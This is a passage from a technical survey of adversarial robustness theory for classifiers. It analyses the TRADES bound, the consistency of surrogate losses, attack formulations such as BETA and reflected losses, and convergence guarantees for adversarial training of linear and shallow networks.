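where the boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. (Zhang and colleagues call the other two the robust and the natural error.) This is an identity, so nothing is lost yet.

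For the earlier Gaussian classes with means 0 and 2 and standard deviation 1, the threshold at 1 has an ordinary error of 15.9% and, at ε = 0.5, a boundary error of 15.0%. These add up to its adversarial error of 30.9%.

Reducing one part can increase the other. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the label alternates, without noise, between stripes of width ε. The Bayes classifier has an ordinary error of 0, but its adversarial error is 100% because every input is within ε of a stripe with the opposite label. Labelling everything +1 gives 50% on both measures, and no classifier has a lower adversarial error.

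### The bound and its proof

Let φ be a non-negative margin loss that is consistent without an adversary and has φ(0) ≥ 1. Let e be the excess surrogate risk of f on unattacked data, and let Ψ⁻¹ be the inverse of the function Ψ from the classical bound of Bartlett and colleagues. Then for every distribution, every measurable f and every λ > 0,

(adversarial error of f) − (best ordinary error) ≤ Ψ⁻¹(e) + E[max φ(f(x′)f(x)/λ)],

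where the maximum runs over all x′ within ε of x. Call the two parts on the right the accuracy term and the stability term. The stability term compares the score at x with the scores around it and does not involve the label. The proof has four steps:

1. Subtracting the best ordinary error from the decomposition leaves the excess ordinary error plus the boundary error.
2. By the classical bound, the excess ordinary error is at most Ψ⁻¹(e).
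3. The boundary error is at most the share of all inputs within ε of the decision boundary, whether f labels them correctly or not.
4. At each of those inputs, some x′ in the ball has f(x′)f(x) ≤ 0. Dividing by λ doesn't change the sign, so φ is at least φ(0) ≥ 1 there. The average of the maximum is therefore at least the share of such inputs.

Step 4 also needs φ to be non-increasing. The theorem doesn't state this condition, but all four losses that Zhang and colleagues list satisfy it. The logistic loss needs base-2 logarithms, since φ(0) is only 0.69 with natural logarithms.

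Step 3 makes the bound loose on noisy data. For the Gaussian threshold, 24.2% of all inputs lie within 0.5 of the boundary, including 9.2% that are already misclassified. The bound counts that 9.2% twice, once as errors and again in the stability term. However, the stability term needs no labels, so it can be estimated on unlabelled data, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

### What the tightness theorem is tight for

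Zhang and colleagues describe the bound as the "tightest possible" over all distributions and all measurable predictors. Their Theorem 3.2 assumes that φ tends to 0 for large margins and that there are at least two possible inputs. For every θ between 0 and 1 and every ξ > 0, there are a distribution, a function f and a λ > 0 such that the left side of the bound equals θ and

Ψ(θ − S) ≤ e ≤ Ψ(θ − S) + ξ,

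where S is the stability term. So at every level of error, the bound is almost an equality in at least one case.

The tightness theorem is proved with a case that has no adversarial examples. Every input is at least as likely to have label +1 as −1, and f is negative everywhere. Since f has no decision boundary, its boundary error is 0, and S is also 0 when λ is small enough. Suppose the label is +1 with probability 0.7 everywhere and f is −0.01 everywhere. The adversarial error is 0.7 and the best ordinary error is 0.3, so θ is 0.4. The excess hinge risk is 0.404, and S is 0 for λ up to 0.0001, so the bound on θ is 0.404. This is nearly tight, but only because f predicts the less likely label everywhere. The theorem shows that no smaller function can replace Ψ⁻¹, which is a fact about ordinary classification. It doesn't test the stability term on any classifier whose predictions an attack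 can change.

A later paper can therefore have a better bound without contradiction. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) derives a bound tighter than the usual worst-case loss. Once an attack has produced a wrong label, this bound uses the loss at a point just past the decision boundary instead of the largest loss in the ball.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the gap between the two sides of the bound, using the hinge loss and a network that separates handwritten 1s from 3s with ε = 0.1. The gap, which they call very small, was 0.006 to 0.007. The left side was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the error it limits, on a problem with almost no noise.

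### The training objective and where it departs from the theorem

For two classes, TRADES minimizes the average of

φ(f(x)y) + max φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ).

The TRADES training objective omits the bound's Ψ⁻¹ to simplify implementation. This changes nothing for the hinge and sigmoid losses, where Ψ⁻¹ is the identity. For the logistic loss, Ψ⁻¹ turns an excess surrogate risk of 0.01 into more than 10 percentage points of error in the bound, so the objective gives small excess risks much less weight than the bound does.

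There is no theorem for more than two classes. Zhang and colleagues replace φ with cross-entropy, both between the label and the predicted probabilities at x and between the predicted probabilities at x and at x′, and move λ outside the loss as a factor 1/λ. Practitioners have since settled on a different objective, which *SORA* (2026) gives as cross-entropy at x plus β = 1/λ times the largest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predicted probabilities at x and x′.

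*On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers* (2021) notes that the cross-entropy of two distributions equals the entropy of one plus the KL divergence between them, and that the released TRADES code uses the divergence to find x′. The entropy depends only on x, so both versions lead to the same attack, but they don't give the same guarantee. If the predicted labels at x and x′ differ, their cross-entropy is at least log 2, so the average cross-entropy divided by log 2 is still an upper bound on the share of inputs near the boundary. The KL divergence can be close to zero even when the labels differ. For example, if the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49 at x and the reverse at x′, the divergence is only 0.0008.

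The KL objective fails in the same way as the convex losses. On the two identical classes, let f be 1/100 at the centre and −1/100 elsewhere. With β = 6, its KL objective is 0.6935, close to the minimum of 0.6931, but its adversarial error is 100%, while the best possible is 50%. The two-class objective from the theorem avoids this problem because its stability term is at least 1 wherever the label can flip, however small the scores. With the hinge loss and λ = 1, that objective is 2 for f and 1 for a constant score of 1.

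The KL form keeps one guarantee. For β = 6 and any number of classes, the adversarial error is at most 1.61 times the TRADES risk, provided the inner maximum is exact. Suppose an attack moves an input x to a point x′ where the model predicts a wrong label. The true label's probability at x′ is then at most 1/2. If its probability p at x is also at most 1/2, the cross-entropy at x is at least log 2. If p is larger, the loss is at least −log p plus 6 times the KL divergence between Bernoulli distributions with parameters p and 1/2, and this sum is never below 0.62. The loss is therefore at least 0.62 in both cases, and the factor 1.61 is the reciprocal of that minimum. The bound is informative when the risk can get close to 0, which requires classes that the adversary can't confuse.

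Training only approximates the maximum. The divergence is smallest at the unperturbed input, where its gradient is zero, so the algorithm first adds a little random noise and then takes, typically, ten gradient steps. According to *THAT* (2021), having many classes causes a further distortion because the many labels with probabilities near zero come to dominate the KL term, which sums over all labels.

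The theorem holds for every λ, so it can't be used to choose one. People choose β by trying values. The next table compares the original CIFAR-10 trials, which tested a small network against a 20-step attack, with later trials by Wu, Song and colleagues in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They trained a transformer mostly on synthetic images and tested it with AutoAttack.

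| β | ResNet-18, 2019: clean / robust | ViT-B/2, 2025: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.2% / 48.2% | 95.2% / 71.2% |
| 3 | 83.8% / 49.7% | 94.4% / 71.3% |
| 4 | 82.9% / 50.3% | 94.1% / 71.1% |
| 5 | 81.7% / 50.6% | 93.4% / 71.0% |

In 2019 a larger β bought robustness at the price of clean accuracy. In the later trials it cost clean accuracy and bought nothing.

### The comparison with the best ordinary error

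The TRADES bound limits how far a classifier's adversarial error can exceed the best ordinary error, whereas adversarial consistency concerns how far that error is from the best adversarial error, which is usually higher than the best ordinary error.

For the Gaussian classes at ε = 0.5, these two optima are 15.9% and 30.9%, so both sides of the bound are at least 0.150 for every f. At ε = 0.9, both sides are at least 0.301. The right side therefore can't reach 0 in either case, and a value of 0.25 at ε = 0.5, for example, is consistent with f being optimal or 10 points worse than optimal.

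The f with the smallest bound need not be the best robust classifier. Suppose 40% of the data lies at x₁, always with label +1, and 60% lies at x₂, with label −1 70% of the time. The points are 1.5ε apart, so their ε-balls overlap. The lowest possible ordinary error is 18%. With the sigmoid loss 1 − tanh(α) and λ = 1, Ψ⁻¹ is the identity, so the training objective equals the bound plus a constant.

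| Classifier | Adversarial error | Left side of the bound | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 everywhere | 42% | 0.24 | 0.468 at best |
| −1 on the ball around x₂, +1 elsewhere | 58% | 0.40 | 0.40 in the limit |

Minimizing the bound selects the worse classifier because the bound is nearly exact for that classifier and loose for the better one. A function with scores of 3 at x₁, −0.01 where the balls overlap and −300 on the rest of the ball around x₂ has a bound of 0.417. Any function that is positive throughout the ball around x₁ has a bound of at least 0.468, so no near-minimizer classifies x₁ robustly.

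The adversarial error counts a wrong label and a correct but vulnerable label equally, but the sigmoid loss is nearly 2 for a confident wrong score and can be barely more than 1 for a vulnerable one. Lowering λ reduces the loss for small positive scores at x₂, and with these weights the objective picks the right classifier once λ is below about 0.22. But for any fixed λ there are other weights at which it again picks the wrong one. The two-class form of TRADES is therefore not adversarially consistent for every distribution, even when f can be any measurable function.

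### The failure for linear models

Awasthi and colleagues proved in 2023 that TRADES is not H-consistent in general. They use linear models w·x with ‖w‖ = 1, Euclidean perturbations with ε = 0.1, and the logistic loss.

In their first example, a perfect robust classifier exists. Two points, (0, −0.109) and (0.994, −0.109), have label +1, and their mirror images through the origin have label −1. The direction w = (0, −1) has a margin of 0.109 on all four points, just enough to withstand the attack. Minimizing the TRADES loss instead gives a direction close to the pair farther from the origin. That pair then has a margin near 1, while the near pair has a margin of about 0.01. The proof lets the weight of the far pair tend to 1, so the resulting adversarial error tends to 0. With equal weights and λ = 1, however, the TRADES solution lies about 10 degrees from the horizontal axis and has an adversarial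 error of 50%.

In the other example, the data are uniform on the unit circle. The labels are certain on three quarters of the circle and equally likely to be either class on the remaining quarter. By symmetry, the stability term is the same for every direction w, whatever λ is, so TRADES reduces to ordinary logistic regression. Its solution points at 18.4 degrees and has an adversarial error of 20.8%. The best direction is 5.7 degrees, which has an adversarial error of 17.3%.

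Awasthi and colleagues contrast this with their smooth adversarial loss, which finds the best direction in both examples. For unit-norm linear models, however, an attack lowers every margin by exactly ε, so the penalty in their loss is constant. This leaves the plain ρ-margin loss, with ρ set to 0.109 in one example and 0.3 in the other. That loss fails on other distributions, as every continuous margin loss does in this class. The theorem does refute a general guarantee for TRADES, but the failure isn't specific to TRADES.

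They also write that the bound of Zhang and colleagues gives no guarantee about the adversarial error itself. That goes too far, because moving the best ordinary error to the other side gives a valid upper limit on the adversarial error of any f. On the handwritten 1s and 3s, this limit was about 1.2%. But the bound can't certify that f is close to the best robust classifier.

### TRADES in practice, 2018 to 2026

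The empirical case for TRADES does not depend on consistency. An entry based on it won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge among about 2,000 submissions. On CIFAR-10, the 2019 paper reported 56.6% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack, compared with 47.0% for the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with the stronger AutoAttack, lists the same two models at 53.1% and 44.0%. The paper's figures were too high for both models, but TRADES still led by about nine points under AutoAttack.

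Weak attacks still overestimate the robustness of networks trained with TRADES. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that multiclass TRADES training can be unstable and produce networks that look more robust than they are. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES has 51.6% accuracy against a 20-step attack and 47.0% against AutoAttack.

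Researchers nevertheless still use TRADES regularly. That 2026 paper treats it as one of three representative training methods, and *SORA* runs it with β = 6, the value Zhang and colleagues recommended in 2019. Others have built variants on the decomposition. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) describes HAT, which adds a term to keep the decision boundary from moving too far from the data, and MART, which combines elements of TRADES and ordinary adversarial training.

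The strongest recent result with a TRADES objective comes from Wu and colleagues, whose largest transformer reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 95.76% clean accuracy. The top entry on RobustBench in April 2026 scored 73.71%. Little of this progress comes from the loss, because Wu and colleagues' smaller transformer scored 71.31% with the same objective. The other 3.66 points came from a larger network and five times as many passes over the data.

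## From consistent losses to consistent training procedures

Consistency is a conditional promise, and whether training actually drives the adversarial surrogate risk to its minimum is a separate matter. Let f be a trained network, R the adversarial surrogate risk on the true distribution, and R* its minimum over all measurable functions. Let g be the function with the lowest R in the class H that the network belongs to. Write R̂ for the same risk averaged over the training examples, and Â for the quantity that training really works with, which uses the perturbations some attack found in place of the worst ones. The excess surrogate risk of f is then a sum of five differences:

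e = [R(f) − R̂(f)] + [R̂(f) − Â(f)] + [Â(f) − R̂(g)] + [R̂(g) − R(g)] + [R(g) − R*].

- R(f) − R̂(f) and R̂(g) − R(g) are small if the sample is large enough for the class.
- R̂(f) − Â(f) is 0 if the attack finds the exact maximum in every ball. Otherwise it is positive, so a weak attack always flatters the network.
- Â(f) − R̂(g) is at most 0 if the outer minimization succeeds.
- R(g) − R* is small if the class is rich enough.

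The consistency theorems use the exact maximum over perturbations, the true distribution and all measurable functions, and they assume that the outer minimization succeeds. Frank's risk bounds only require the surrogate risk to be within a finite e of its minimum, and H-consistency bounds replace the measurable functions with a hypothesis class H, but both still assume the exact maximum. For the ρ-margin loss, the excess error is at most e, so an attack that finds losses 0.02 below the worst case on average adds at most 2 percentage points to the bound.

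### Attacks that miss the maximum

In *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise* (2021), Zou, Frei and Gu used the formula for the worst attack on a linear model to prove guarantees for halfspaces trained adversarially on noisy labels. Their guarantee is better for a non-convex sigmoidal loss than for convex losses.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) can fail to find the worst-case perturbation for a neural network. *Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training* (2021) reports that PGD attacks can be very sensitive to where they start. For networks with one hidden layer, it avoids this problem by training them through a convex program that bounds the adversarial training objective from above.

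*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019) proves a weaker guarantee, that gradient descent on a wide enough network brings the loss under the training attack down to about the best worst-case loss available near the starting weights. If the training attack was projected gradient ascent, then that attack can't defeat the network. The theorem doesn't cover stronger attacks, so it controls the outer minimization but doesn't bound R̂(f) − Â(f).

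The evidence that this difference is small is still empirical. Mądry and colleagues found that the maxima were tightly clustered, and conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much higher ones. But even an attack that reaches the highest loss in the ball can leave the predicted label unchanged.

### The highest loss need not be an error

A loss that upper-bounds the 0-1 loss suits the learner, because lowering the bound also pushes the error down. It suits the attacker less well, because raising the bound need not raise the error. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) bases its argument on this asymmetry.

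Suppose there are ten classes and an attacker can reach two points. At the first, the model gives the true label probability 0.11, one other class 0.09 and the remaining eight 0.10 each. At the second, it gives the true label 0.49 and one other class 0.51. The cross-entropy is 2.21 at the first point and 0.71 at the second, so an attacker who maximizes it picks the first, even though the model classifies that point correctly and misclassifies the second.

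Robey and colleagues also give an example in which the attacker can move the input anywhere within a Euclidean ball of radius 0.8. The three classes have scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁, and the input is (0, −1) with label 1. Within the ball, the cross-entropy is highest at (0, −0.2), where it is 0.970 and label 1 still has the highest score, 0.2 against 0 for the other two. At (0.57, −0.43) the cross-entropy is lower, 0.920, but label 3 scores higher than label 1, 0.57 to 0.43.

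With two classes, the highest loss in the ball always lies at the lowest margin. With three or more, it may not, because cross-entropy sums over all the rival classes, and raising two rivals' scores a little can increase the loss more than raising one rival's score above the true label's.

The remedy is to give the attacker a different objective. For every wrong label j, the attacker maximizes the score of j minus the score of the true label, then keeps the perturbation with the largest difference. That perturbation is an adversarial example if the difference is positive, and the ball contains none if it is negative. The learner still minimizes cross-entropy at the attacker's point. Since the two players now optimize different functions, the game is no longer zero-sum.

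The earlier bound still holds for the usual formulation, so the adversarial error is at most 1.44 times the adversarial cross-entropy risk, even when the point with the highest loss in a ball is classified correctly. Robey and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that this formulation "voids all guarantees" on robustness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which includes their paper as a chapter, still overstates the flaw by calling it fundamental. The non-zero-sum risk satisfies the same inequality and is never larger, because it uses the loss at one point of the ball instead of the largest loss, so it can only tighten the bound.

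The non-zero-sum formulation of Robey and colleagues does not make cross-entropy consistent, at least for two classes. In that case the zero-sum and non-zero-sum formulations pick the same perturbation, so the non-zero-sum risk is the adversarial logistic risk, which the example with two identical classes shows is not consistent. Robey and colleagues leave the consistency of their method to future work.

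### Does the better attack help in training?

The attack, called BETA, gave estimates of robust accuracy only 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than AutoAttack's on nine leading CIFAR-10 models, and it ran about five times faster. This performance comes more from attacking each wrong label separately than from the new formulation. APGD-T, an existing attack that also targets individual labels, was at least as strong as BETA on all nine models with the same number of steps.

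Robey and colleagues compared ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation radius of 8/255. They tested each network at the checkpoint that did best on held-out data and again at the end of training, because adversarially trained networks tend to lose robustness on new images late in training (robust overfitting). APGD is a variant of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

| Training method | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Under 40-step PGD, best / last | Under APGD, best / last |
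|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 45.9% / 39.5% | 44.4% / 42.6% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6% | 47.8% / 42.9% | 43.3% / 41.3% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 45.2% / 45.0% | 44.3% / 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 49.2% / 48.7% | 45.3% / 45.3% |

At the best checkpoint, the methods are within about two points of each other under APGD. They differ more clearly in overfitting, since BETA's networks lose almost no robust accuracy between the best and final checkpoints. Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting is an artifact of the wrong surrogate. The table supports a weaker version of this claim, because the PGD-trained network loses 6.4 points under 40-step PGD but only 1.7 under APGD. APGD is normally the stronger attack, yet it unexpectedly finds fewer errors on the final network than plain PGD does. The amount of overfitting that BETA could eliminate therefore depends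 on which attack gives the more reliable measurement. BETA also needs a separate attack for each wrong label, nine on CIFAR-10, so training takes considerably more computation.

### Reflecting the loss

Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, start from the same asymmetry but work with two classes. Their attacker maximizes the reflected logistic loss −log(1 + e^z), where z is the margin. This loss is concave and lies below the 0-1 loss, whereas the ordinary logistic loss log(1 + e^(−z)) is convex.

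The logistic loss and the reflected loss both decrease strictly in z, so the same points in a ball maximize both. Their gradients differ, however. At a margin of 5, the slope of the logistic loss has size 0.007 and that of the reflected loss 0.993. An attack on a confidently correct input therefore barely moves under the logistic loss.

On a network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s without an adversary, a Euclidean PGD attack raised the error to 0.3% with the ordinary loss and to 25.6% with the reflected loss. Attacks that use only the sign of the gradient gave identical errors with either loss, as expected, since rescaling a gradient doesn't change its sign. In training, the reflected loss helped on the digits but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy with 16 attack steps at 8/255 was 48.8% with reflection and 48.9% without.

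With more than two classes, an attack has to choose which wrong label to target. Mianjy and Arora target the most likely one, and show by example that this can fail. Suppose the three labels have scores 2x₁, x₁ and 10x₂, and the attack can move the input (1, 0) by at most 0.3. Label 2 is the most likely wrong label at (1, 0), but its score stays below label 1's everywhere within that radius. Label 3 has the lowest score at (1, 0) but the highest at (1, 0.3). BETA avoids this failure by trying every wrong label.

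Reflection makes it possible to prove that the attack itself converges, whereas other analyses of training had assumed an oracle in its place. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer of m leaky ReLU units, which pass positive inputs unchanged and multiply negative ones by a slope α. If the two classes are linearly separable with a margin γ larger than ε, training with these attacks reaches a β-robust error of order ξ after about 1/((γ − ε)²ξ²) steps, for any width m and any bounded starting weights. The β-robust error counts an input only if some attack pushes its margin below −β when the hidden weights are scaled to total length 1.

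If the output weights are ±κ, the theorem requires β ≥ 2(1 − α)κ√m · ε. Moving the input by ε changes the scaled score by at most κ√m · ε, so for any α below 1/2, including the common choice of 0.01, no attack can push a correctly classified input as far as −β. The β-robust error then counts only inputs that the network gets wrong without an attack, so the guarantee provides no information about robustness. A corollary makes β arbitrarily small by shrinking κ, but this shrinks every score in proportion, so the problem remains. At α = 1 the network is linear and β can be 0, so the guarantee covers the full robust error. Mianjy and Arora list β = 0 for nonlinear networks as an open problem.

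### An attack budget shared across the data

Le and colleagues study a more general adversary, which may replace the data distribution with any distribution within Wasserstein-p distance ε that keeps the labels. For p = ∞, this is the usual adversary, which can move each input by at most ε. For finite p, only the average of distance^p is limited, so the adversary can use all the allowed movement on the inputs that need to move least to be misclassified.

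Suppose half the inputs lie 0.15 from the nearest error and half lie 1 away, and ε = 0.1. The usual adversary can't move any of them into error. With p = 2 the adversary can move 0.01/0.0225, or 44%, of the data into error, and with p = 1 it can move 52.5%.

They also prove a theorem on how far a surrogate's ranking of classifiers can diverge from the ranking by worst-case error. For cross-entropy, the hinge loss and the logistic loss, among others, and for every radius and every p, there are data and two classifiers such that the first has a worst-case error of 0 and the second has a worst-case error arbitrarily close to 1, but the second has the lower worst-case loss.

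A single example with ten classes shows why. A classifier that scores the true label slightly above the other nine, which are tied, is correct, and if its scores are the same for every input, no attack can change that. Its cross-entropy is still close to log 10, or 2.30. A classifier that ties the true label with one other label and scores the rest very low is wrong, since ties count as errors, but its cross-entropy is close to log 2, or 0.69. Consistency allows the wrong classifier to have the lower loss because neither loss is near the minimum of 0.

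A shared budget also gives the surrogate a new way to mislead an attack. An adversary who maximizes cross-entropy can spend the budget on pushing inputs that are already wrong further into error. Le and colleagues therefore use gradients of score differences only to find nearby errors, and then solve a linear program that allocates the budget to maximize the error rate itself. On one CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with 84.6% clean accuracy and a radius of 8/255, they compared their search for nearby errors with AutoAttack, using the same allocation step for both:

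| Adversary | Accuracy, their search | Accuracy, AutoAttack's points |
|---|---|---|
| p = ∞ | 58.5% | 55.5% |
| p = 2 | 25.2% | 35.0% |
| p = 1 | 12.9% | 18.9% |

For the usual adversary, AutoAttack is still the stronger attack. For p = 2, the search gave the lowest accuracy on all 18 networks tested across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with mean accuracies 4 to 7 points below those of the next best method.

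Their evidence that real networks trigger the disagreement is weaker. They compared a reference CIFAR-10 network with eight others and named one of the eight that had both higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy than the reference for every p. The other cases use single images, selected so that one network is wrong with a low loss and the other is right with a high one. These show that the disagreement exists in trained networks, but not how common it is.

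### When the outer minimization is the obstacle

On linearly separable data with a small enough ε, the logistic loss is adversarially consistent, and for a linear model the inner maximum can be computed exactly. The only remaining difficulty is the outer minimization, which can still be slow.

*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) analyzes gradient descent for this problem when the adversary can change every coordinate by up to ε. The adversarial logistic loss of an example is log(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁)), where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. With any constant step size, the direction of w converges to the separator with the largest margin on the attacked data. After t steps, the distance to this limit is on the order of ln ln t / ln t, and this rate can't be improved in general. That expression is still 0.19 after a million steps, but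 a classifier can classify every attacked training example correctly long before its direction is close to the limit.

The loss falls roughly like 1/t, but the constant depends on the data, and no rate holds for all data sets. For every ε below 2 and every sufficiently large number of steps T, Feng and Paudice construct a data set on which the loss after T steps is above a constant that depends only on ε, whatever the step size. Without an adversary, a well-chosen large step size reduces the loss to order 1/T², up to logarithmic factors.

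Their data set has a single example, with one coordinate equal to 2 and an enormous number of tiny ones. The adversary can overwhelm every tiny coordinate, so the weight on each should be 0. But gradient steps overshoot 0 and keep flipping the weight's sign, and each such weight adds ε|w_j| to the penalty. With enough tiny coordinates, these penalties outweigh the progress on the useful one. Making T gradient steps fail this way takes 16T⁴ coordinates, or 1.6 billion for 100 steps, so the result limits what one can prove for all data sets but doesn't predict what happens on ordinary ones.

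Training on a finite sample adds error even in this convex setting. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (2025) reports simulations of logistic regression, spread over ten agents with ten examples each, in which the gap between the adversarial risk on the training data and on new data grew with both the radius and the number of training steps.

### A guarantee for shallow networks

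Li and Telgarsky control every part of the excess risk except the inner maximum. The inputs lie in the unit ball, the labels may be arbitrarily noisy, and the perturbation sets can be balls or more general shapes. The network has one hidden layer of m ReLU units with random initial weights, and training changes only that layer.

The procedure runs full-batch gradient descent on the logistic loss, and at each step an oracle supplies the exact worst-case perturbation of every example. Training stops once the weights have moved a preset distance from their initial values, and the procedure returns the network that had the lowest adversarial training risk during training.

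The bound compares this network with any reference network whose weights lie near the starting point. Apart from a factor close to 1 on the reference network's risk, it has three error terms:

- An optimization term falls in proportion to the number of steps.
- A sampling term falls like 1/√n with n examples. Under attack it also grows like √m, a dependence that disappears when the perturbations do, so the number of examples has to grow faster than the width.
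- A width term falls like 1/m^(1/6) and pays for treating the network as linear in its weights near the start.

It remains to check that the class is rich enough. Wide networks of this kind can approximate any continuous function, and Li and Telgarsky prove that continuous functions achieve the same lowest adversarial surrogate risk as measurable ones. So for any tolerance ξ, with enough units, steps and examples, the adversarial logistic risk is within order ξ of the lowest possible over all measurable functions. They also give settings that depend only on n, under which the risk converges to the optimum with probability 1.

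With the parameters chosen in the proof, the width grows like 1/ξ⁸ and the sample size like 1/ξ¹⁰, so halving ξ takes about a thousand times as many examples. These rates leave out the complexity of the function being approximated, which usually increases as ξ falls. The proof shows that these sizes suffice in the worst case, and real training may need far less.

None of this contradicts the theorem that convex losses are not consistent. Li and Telgarsky's training result concerns the adversarial logistic risk, while the theorem concerns the step from that risk to the error at threshold 0. Both can hold, as the example of two identical classes shows. The network's output is multiplied by a scaling factor that goes to 0 under Li and Telgarsky's settings, so the untrained network's scores are tiny and its adversarial logistic risk is barely above the minimum of log 2. If the adversary can reach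 scores of both signs from every input, it can cause an error on every input at threshold 0.

Their theorem on thresholds then implies that the trained network has nearly optimal adversarial error when its output is cut at the right threshold. If the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy, the threshold can stay at 0 because the logistic loss is consistent in that case. This consistency result assumes that the perturbation sets are ε-balls, so the data must lie at least ε from the boundary of the unit ball. The training proof is specific to the logistic loss, so it doesn't directly apply to the ρ-margin loss, which would need no threshold adjustment on any distribution.

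The oracle is the assumption furthest from practice, since Li and Telgarsky know of no efficient algorithm that finds optimal attacks on a network. They ask whether training against PGD could still protect against optimal attacks, and suspect that a guarantee against PGD alone may be the best achievable. Early stopping is closer to practice, since practitioners also stop early to avoid robust overfitting. But they probably stop much later than the proof allows, because the proof requires the weights to stay close to their initial values.
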